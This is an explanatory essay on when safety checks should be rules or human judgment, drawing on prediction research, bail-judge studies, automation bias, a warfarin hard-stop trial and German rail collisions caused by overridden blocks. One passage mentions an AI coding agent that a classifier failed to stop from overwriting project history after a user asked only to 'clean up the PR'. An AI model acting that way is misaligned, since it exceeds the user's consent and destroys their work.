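In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a statistical formula predicted outcomes, such as a patient's recovery, for the same people. The formula usually did at least as well as the experts.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies on health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the experts. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health predictions and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate. The advantage is therefore consistent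 but modest, and in many studies the two methods were about equal.

These results don't transfer directly to preconditions. Statisticians fit their formulas to records of what happened, so each factor's weight reflects how well it predicts the outcome. People who write preconditions usually choose the conditions from experience and join them with "and". A precondition written this way will give consistent answers, but nobody has tested its thresholds against outcomes.

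### Different answers to the same case

Consistency is a real advantage, because people often disagree about identical cases. When Yan's assistant asked to delete an old work timesheet permanently, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action said yes and 22 said no. If two of them were picked at random, the chance that they disagreed would be

(2 × 12 × 22) / (34 × 33) = 47%

Some of that disagreement may reflect different views about what an assistant should do rather than mistakes. Still, whether the file was deleted depended on who was deciding, whereas a validator would have returned the same result for everyone.

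Courts provide better evidence on whether such differences are errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm gives them a risk score and a recommendation, which they often override. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

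A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Some of the algorithm's 80 will be people the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated this from similar defendants whom other judges released, which is possible because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random.

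Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference to how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent offence, and became more likely to detain other people whose own risk was low.

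The researchers also built an algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the facts on file. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they added noise when they departed from their usual pattern. The better judges did better than the predictions, so their departures were useful. This is the clearest evidence that discretion can help, but few of these judges used it well. The better judges didn't stand out in age, politics or years of experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An organisation would probably have to measure its reviewers' decisions to find out which reviewers to trust with exceptions.

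### Predicting an outcome and permitting an action

Angelova and colleagues could score the judges because judges have one legal objective and the courts record the results. Safety decisions often include a question that outcomes can't settle. A formula fitted to past breakages might well predict better than a dispatcher how likely a rail is to break 25 hours after its last inspection. But the decision also depends on whether it is permissible to take that risk to bring stranded passengers home. The train's safe arrival wouldn't prove that the dispatcher was right to send it, since most reckless decisions also end without an accident.

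The research on prediction therefore supports using formulas to estimate risks, but it doesn't show that formulas are better at choosing which risks to accept. It also doesn't show that people choose well, because there is no agreed right answer to compare their choices with.

Whether an action is allowed can also depend on what somebody has agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user can resolve this by answering a question, because they have the right to give permission. A program can only infer whether they have already given it, even if it predicts the damage more accurately.

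### Reviewing a machine's answer

If a validator checks a plan before a person does, the person may approve it because it passed. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. It matters most for hazards missing from the validator's model, which only the person could catch.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and its errors were frequent, so the figures may not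 match those in a real clinic.

The effect isn't always that strong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result or gave experts unfamiliar tasks, while the other four all had experts doing their own kind of work. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise offers only partial protection. Training may also help, since in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) people from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public.

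Explaining the machine's answer often fails to prevent automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that overly technical or simple ones can increase misplaced trust. Making people verify the answer themselves was more promising. On a railway, the dispatcher could record where the last train is before seeing the validator's result. The European Union's AI Act requires less. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, providers of high-risk systems must enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

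Automated advice can also change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a judge who follows the recommendation has some protection if the defendant later commits a crime. A dispatcher could have the same incentive to approve any plan that passes the validator.

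People can also rely on machines too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 10 that described over-reliance and related biases, and others that described clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a system make mistakes. A validator with many false blocks could likewise lead dispatchers to dismiss or distrust it.

### When a rule pays for itself

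As Kaplow argued, rules take more effort to create but less to apply. Suppose it takes F minutes to write a rule, a minutes to apply it to a case and j minutes for a person to judge a case without it. Over n cases, the rule saves time if

F + an < jn, or n > F / (j − a)

If the rule takes 40 hours (2,400 minutes) to write and 1 minute to apply, and judging a case takes 10 minutes, the rule saves 9 minutes per case. The total time saved exceeds the time spent writing the rule from the 267th case onward (2,400 / 9 ≈ 266.7).

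The number of decisions needed to recover the time spent writing a rule depends heavily on how long each decision takes. Hossain's reviewers took about 33 seconds with the fullest display. At that rate, an instant automatic check that took 40 hours to write would save that much time after about 4,300 decisions. An agent that produces 200 requests a day would reach that number in 22 days, but an office that handles five a day would need more than two years. If the railway's rule needs eight hours of revision every year, it takes 54 cases a year to recover that time.

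Kaplow also notes a benefit that this calculation leaves out. People can adjust their plans to a rule if they can easily find out in advance how it applies to them. A freight company that knows about a 24-hour inspection limit can schedule its train to meet the limit, instead of learning at the section boundary that that day's dispatcher won't accept a 25-hour-old inspection.

The calculation so far assumes that the rule and the person make equally costly mistakes. Let eᵣ be the rule's error rate, eⱼ the person's, and L the average cost of an error, expressed in minutes. The break-even point becomes

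n > F / [(j − a) + (eⱼ − eᵣ)L]

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it is zero or negative, the rule never pays. Suppose an average error costs 10 hours (600 minutes) and the person is wrong in 2% of cases:

| Rule's error rate | Saving per case | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 minutes | 160 |
| 2% | 9 minutes | 267 |
| 3% | 3 minutes | 800 |
| 4% | −3 minutes | The rule never pays |

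The rule stops being worthwhile once its error rate is 1.5 percentage points above the person's. Beyond that, each additional case adds to the loss, so a railway will lose more by encoding a common situation badly than a rare one.

Averaging all errors together also hides the difference between a false block, which may waste half an hour, and a missed hazard, which may kill people. Suppose a missed hazard is as bad as losing a million minutes. If the rule misses one more hazard than the person in every 100,000 cases, that adds an average loss of 10 minutes per case, which is more than the 9 minutes the rule saves. If the person misses one more than the rule, the saving rises to 19 minutes per case, and the rule produces a net saving from the 127th case.

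Few organisations can measure a difference that small. If a railway applies its rule 267 times without missing a hazard, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1.1%, which is more than a thousand times the difference that decided the example. Planted test cases, like Anthropic's dangerous commands, provide evidence faster because testers don't have to wait for real hazards. A railway could give its dispatchers and its validator the same simulated cases, including enough safe ones to count the false blocks.

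## Hard stops, overrides and exceptions

A check that blocks a safe action can do harm if nobody can override it. But anyone who can override the check can also let a dangerous action through. How often each happens depends on who can override the check, how much effort it takes, and what that person knows at the time.

### Who can release a block

Hospitals have years of experience with this problem, because their prescribing software checks doctors' orders for risky doses and drug combinations. The ways they connect a check to a person would also work on a railway or with an AI agent:

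| Arrangement | Who can let the action go ahead | What they have to go on | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person at the controls, without responding | The message, if they read it | That the message appeared |
| Dismissible warning | The same person, by closing it | The message and their own knowledge | Who closed it, and perhaps a reason from a menu |
| Nearly hard stop | The same person, after a deliberately awkward procedure | The same, with more time to reconsider | A statement that the action was necessary |
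| Second person's approval | Somebody else, such as a pharmacist or signaller | The first person's account, and whatever they check themselves | Both names, the reason and the evidence |
| Block without override | Nobody, until the condition becomes true | Nothing, because nobody decides | The refusal and the condition that failed |

The last two are hard stops, because the person at the controls can't release them alone. The lock-out that kept the Warsaw crew from braking was a block without override.

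Medical researchers use the term less consistently. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts an alert as a hard stop only if it prevents the action altogether or needs a third party to release it. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* also includes stops that users can get past with significant effort, such as consulting a pharmacist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that prescribers must answer before they can continue. When researchers report that "hard stops" succeeded, the alerts may therefore have been questions that doctors could answer without consulting anyone.

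### The Philadelphia drug trial

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop at two Philadelphia teaching hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007. It applied to prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. Strom told Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, that this was one of very few drug interactions researchers had shown to matter.

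The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one group, the software blocked the drug combination unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, and 342 set off an alert. The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

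| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering with the nearly hard stop were 0.12 times the odds under usual practice (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). But the university's review board ended the trial early because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had not received a drug when they needed it. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin, though none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because its members were so sure the stop would work that they thought it unethical to leave other patients with the usual safeguard.

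The trial shows that a hard stop changes what clinicians do far more than the usual safeguard did. If clinicians had responded to the 194 alerts at the usual rate, they would have changed about 26 orders. The stop therefore produced about 85 extra changes and four known treatment delays, or one delay for every 21 extra changes. Whether the extra changes justified the delays depends on how many of those patients would otherwise have bled, which the main result doesn't measure. If one in 20 would have had a serious bleed, the stop prevented about four. The review board could identify the patients whose treatment was late, but not those who would have bled without the stop.

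A "desired" response wasn't always the right one. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals still received both drugs, and Strom said this was sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV. A rule against a combination, like VAL's advice about Bob's book, also doesn't specify which half to change, so the clinician had to work out which drug to drop. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, describe the warfarin delays as inadvertent discontinuation.

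The hospitals abandoned the stop, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality. They went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber, which had changed 13.5% of orders.

Most later studies also found that prescribing alerts changed behaviour. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, including the Philadelphia trial, and 58 reported better prescribing. The share was 8 of 13 among randomised trials and 50 of 56 among studies with weaker designs, so the overall figure probably overstates the alerts' effect. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients. Seven of these found a benefit, two found no significant effect, one was the Philadelphia trial, and one found a rise in infections after surgery, which its researchers considered within acceptable limits.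 The review distinguishes alerts that require a response from those that don't, but it doesn't distinguish hard stops from dismissible warnings.

Whether people accept a hard stop may depend on how often it appears. Powers and colleagues, quoted by TechTarget, mention a study in which clinicians accepted the hard stops well, probably because they rarely saw them. Powers and colleagues also recommend involving users throughout the design and looking carefully for possible harms.

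### Why overriding becomes a habit

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A check catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 blocks are correct, or about one in 21. If the check caught every dangerous request, 100 of 2,098 blocks would be correct, which is still about one in 21. For half of the blocks to be correct, the check could block only 0.1% of safe requests, a twentieth of its present rate.

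A dispatcher who overrides every block will be right 95% of the time, and experience may not correct the habit for a long while. The chance that a new dispatcher's first 20 blocks are all false is 0.953²⁰, or about 38%. If one in ten mistaken overrides causes an accident, a dispatcher who overrides everything will have about one accident in 212 overrides, and each of the others will get the train moving without harm.

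There is still good reason to investigate a blocked request, because it has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous, compared with about one in 98,000 for an allowed request. If each investigation takes ten minutes, finding one real hazard takes about three and a half hours. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a train collision, but may be too much for preventing a mild rash.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined the 101,492 allergy alerts that an Alabama hospital's software showed to prescribers in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts, and 98.5% even when the patient's recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

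Many of these overrides were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record; the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the drug before, and in 52% they had taken it after the allergy was recorded. But prescribers treated serious and mild reactions almost alike, which suggests that they often overrode alerts without considering them individually.

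The log doesn't reliably show which overrides were justified. The most common reason given for an override was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Physicians told the researchers that they could often predict a false alert and would pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. To find the bad overrides, a hospital would have to look at the patients' records instead.

### The substitute signal at Bad Aibling

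On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided on the single track between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor in Bavaria. Eleven people died, and one of the seriously injured died two months later. Germany's federal railway accident investigation agency, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, published the official account, *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling*, in 2018.

One dispatcher at Bad Aibling controlled the signals there and at Kolbermoor. The timetable had the trains passing each other at Kolbermoor, but he thought they would pass at Bad Aibling, so he cleared the signal for the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor. He then noticed his mistake about the timetable but didn't notice that he had already cleared that signal.

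| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 6:39 | The dispatcher clears the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor |
| From 6:39 | He tries to clear the eastbound train to leave Bad Aibling, and the interlocking refuses |
| 6:43 | He uses a substitute signal to let the eastbound train leave |
| 6:45 | He uses a second one to let it past the next signal, and the westbound train leaves on time |
| 6:46:20 | He makes an emergency call, but it goes to trackside staff and not to the trains |
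| 6:47:02 | The collision damages the overhead line and causes a short circuit |

An interlocking is equipment that keeps signals from giving conflicting permissions. Here, the interlocking correctly held the eastbound signal at stop because the dispatcher had already given the single track to a train coming the other way. In planning terms, a precondition was false, so the check blocked the action.

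The dispatcher thought the refusal was a fault. He tried to release the lock on the track with an auxiliary button, which had no effect. If he had pressed that button together with the one for the opposite direction, the signal at Kolbermoor would have returned to stop. Instead, he used the substitute signal, an extra light that lets a driver pass a main signal at stop. It required some technical conditions, such as locked points at the first signal, but did not check for an oncoming train. It also imposed no significant speed restriction on the eastbound train.

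Dispatchers at Bad Aibling rarely overrode the signals. They had used substitute signals only 12 times in three months, including twice on the morning of the accident, and the investigators found a plausible explanation for every earlier use. Rare overriding carries a different risk from habitual overriding, because people get little practice in deciding when a refusal is correct. Researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, who analysed the accident for the investigation, recommended regular training under realistic conditions.

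The control panel made the refusal hard to understand. On the neighbouring line to Heufeld, a cleared route lit up in yellow, but between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor the track stayed dark. A small light showed that the section was locked, but not in which direction. A 1984 instruction had called for controls that displayed the direction and required the dispatcher to change it deliberately. The instruction applied to existing equipment only as far as funds allowed, and nobody had added the controls at Bad Aibling.

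Under the safety rules, the dispatcher had to establish that the last train had left the track, or else order the eastbound driver to drive on sight, before using the substitute signal. He did neither and instead relied on a check of the panel, which the rules didn't permit in this situation. The rules were also written for a different dispatcher at each station, who would secure the far end and confirm it. Because he controlled both ends, he would have had to exchange those messages with himself.

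He had also been playing a game on his phone until 6:40:47, which a court expert thought had probably made him less attentive. In *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, the railway researcher Pachl (2019) agrees that the game distracted him but argues that it can't explain the accident alone. The decisive mistake was assuming a fault too soon, and Pachl notes that staff made the same kind of mistake in other German incidents.

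Under Swiss railway rules, a dispatcher whose signal won't clear must assume that they have left out a step or that traffic is preventing it from clearing, and may suspect a fault only after ruling these out. Germany's infrastructure company adopted the same wording in 2018. The rule is easier to follow where false blocks are rare, because a dispatcher whose blocks are wrong 20 times out of 21 has to act against experience every time.

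Bad Aibling is strong evidence against an override with so few conditions, but it doesn't show that railways should have no overrides. Investigators write long reports about overrides that kill people, while the other ten uses of the override at Bad Aibling, including two on this stretch because of a stranded train, appear only as lines in a table.

### Blocks that one person released

A rule can require a second person's approval even when the equipment doesn't. On 14 February 2022, a suburban train near Munich passed a signal showing stop at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn station. The train protection system stopped it automatically within the safe area. According to the same agency's *Train collision at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn station on 14/02/2022* (2025), the driver then cancelled the stop and drove on into a section where another train was standing. One person died, and 57 were injured.

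The rules required the driver to speak to the signaller and get authorisation before continuing, but the equipment didn't enforce this hard stop and let him continue without doing either. The equipment had also stopped him on the way into the station, and he had continued without calling the signaller then too. The investigators think he probably thought the second stop was a repeat of the first and didn't realise he had passed a signal at stop.

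They had foreseen the danger and in 2015 recommended studying whether trains could enforce contact with the signaller after an automatic stop. They know of no technical measure that followed. Industry associations argued, among other things, that a different system would eventually replace this one, and companies relied on training instead.

Before the 2022 collision near Altheim, the dispatcher reset the axle counters while a train was still in the section. He had carried out one of the required checks, which was to watch for the end of the train to confirm that it had left, but he watched the wrong train. *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* points out that the procedure depended on one person getting everything right. The investigators recommended a design that forces the dispatcher to wait for a result from somebody else, such as the driver.

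### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, these people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system safely. The article was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027.

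The article mostly protects the power to override and puts few conditions on its use. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions for some police and border work. For other systems, an organisation has to decide when an override needs a second person.

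### Designing an exception path

An exception path is a second way of taking an action, with its own conditions, for cases that the ordinary check refuses. On the single-track railway, it could be a separate action:

```
(:action enter-on-sight
  :parameters (?t - train ?s - section)
  :precondition (and (at-boundary ?t ?s)
                     (far-signal-at-stop ?s)
                     (trains-located ?s)
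                     (second-person-approved ?t ?s)
                     (on-sight-order ?t ?s))
  :effect (and (in ?t ?s)
               (not (at-boundary ?t ?s))
               (not (clear ?s))
               (not (second-person-approved ?t ?s))))
```

This action doesn't require clear(S), because a dispatcher needs the action when that fact is false or in doubt. Instead, the signal at the far end must be at stop, somebody must have located every train that could be in the section, a second person must have approved the movement, and the driver must have an order to drive on sight. No action in the model should produce the approval, or the planner would treat it as a subgoal.

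Adding an exception can also break the ordinary rule. Suppose a rescue engine enters S, finds that it can't move the disabled train and leaves without it. The original exit action then makes clear(S) true while the disabled train is still there, so the ordinary check would admit a third train at full speed. The author has to change exit so that it restores clear(S) only when the last train has left. The invariant n + c ≤ 1 also fails, because the exception deliberately allows two trains in the section. Their safety depends instead on the driver's ability to stop in time.

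The evidence for an exception should come from a different source than the reading in doubt. At Altheim the driver's radio reports were such a source, and they were correct, but the rules didn't cover a disagreement between the driver and the display. The exception path should also require that confirmation has actually been received. At Bad Aibling the dispatcher was waiting for the westbound driver to call to say his train had stopped at Kolbermoor, as drivers usually did. No rule required that call, and the dispatcher released the eastbound train without it.

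The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung suggested making the substitute signal unavailable whenever the opposite exit signal is clear. This would have stopped the eastbound train. But a fault that made the opposite signal look clear would then block both the main signal and the substitute. The railway would need a slower procedure for that case, such as a written order after a call to the other driver.

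An override path needs several time limits. After Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn, the investigators recommended that trains give drivers time to think after an automatic stop. Approvals should also expire, because the facts behind them can change. The last effect of enter-on-sight deletes the approval, so each approval covers a single movement, and the system could also cancel any approval not used within ten minutes. The person giving approval needs a deadline too. For example, if a pharmacist doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the request could go to a senior doctor, so that the patient isn't left waiting, as patients were in the Philadelphia trial.

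A second person adds little if they only hear the first person's explanation. The two signallers at Bruchköbel and Nidderau talked to each other and both treated a correct "occupied" reading as a fault. The second person should have to check something independently, such as where the last train is now. This is harder to arrange at small stations where one dispatcher covers several sites, but nobody else there is likely to notice a mistake.

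People will still approve some exceptions wrongly, so the exception procedure should limit the damage. The investigators found that only Germany and Austria let dispatchers use a substitute signal without further restrictions, such as requiring drivers to drive on sight or at a much lower speed. A fully loaded train of the type at Bad Aibling needs 291 metres to stop from 100 km/h, including the driver's reaction time, and the two trains met on a curve. Driving on sight gives drivers a chance to stop, although it doesn't make two trains less likely to enter the same section.

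Afterwards, somebody has to review the exceptions and correct the rule. In the Alabama hospital, the software kept warning about drugs that patients had taken since their allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of its alerts safely by using the records of those doses. If a reviewer could remove 70% of the false blocks in the earlier example without losing any correct ones, about one block in seven would be correct instead of one in 21.

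Counting overrides isn't enough for such a review, because people also override correct blocks. Reviewers need to check a sample of overrides against what was true at the time. For this they need records made when the override happens, with no default reason. At Bad Aibling, the dispatcher filled in the log entries for the two substitute signals from memory after the collision. Since the Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn collision, the train company DB Regio has required drivers to report each automatic stop electronically by the end of the journey, with its cause and the signaller's approval. The form can't stop a driver from continuing without approval, but it makes it easier to find out how often drivers do.

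A review also needs a deadline for changing the system. The instruction to improve panels like the one at Bad Aibling was issued 31 years before the trains collided there, and more than six years passed between the 2015 recommendation on automatic stops and the collision at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn. In February 2025 Germany's rail regulator decided to try non-technical measures first, monitor their effect, and consider changing the trains only if those measures don't work well enough.
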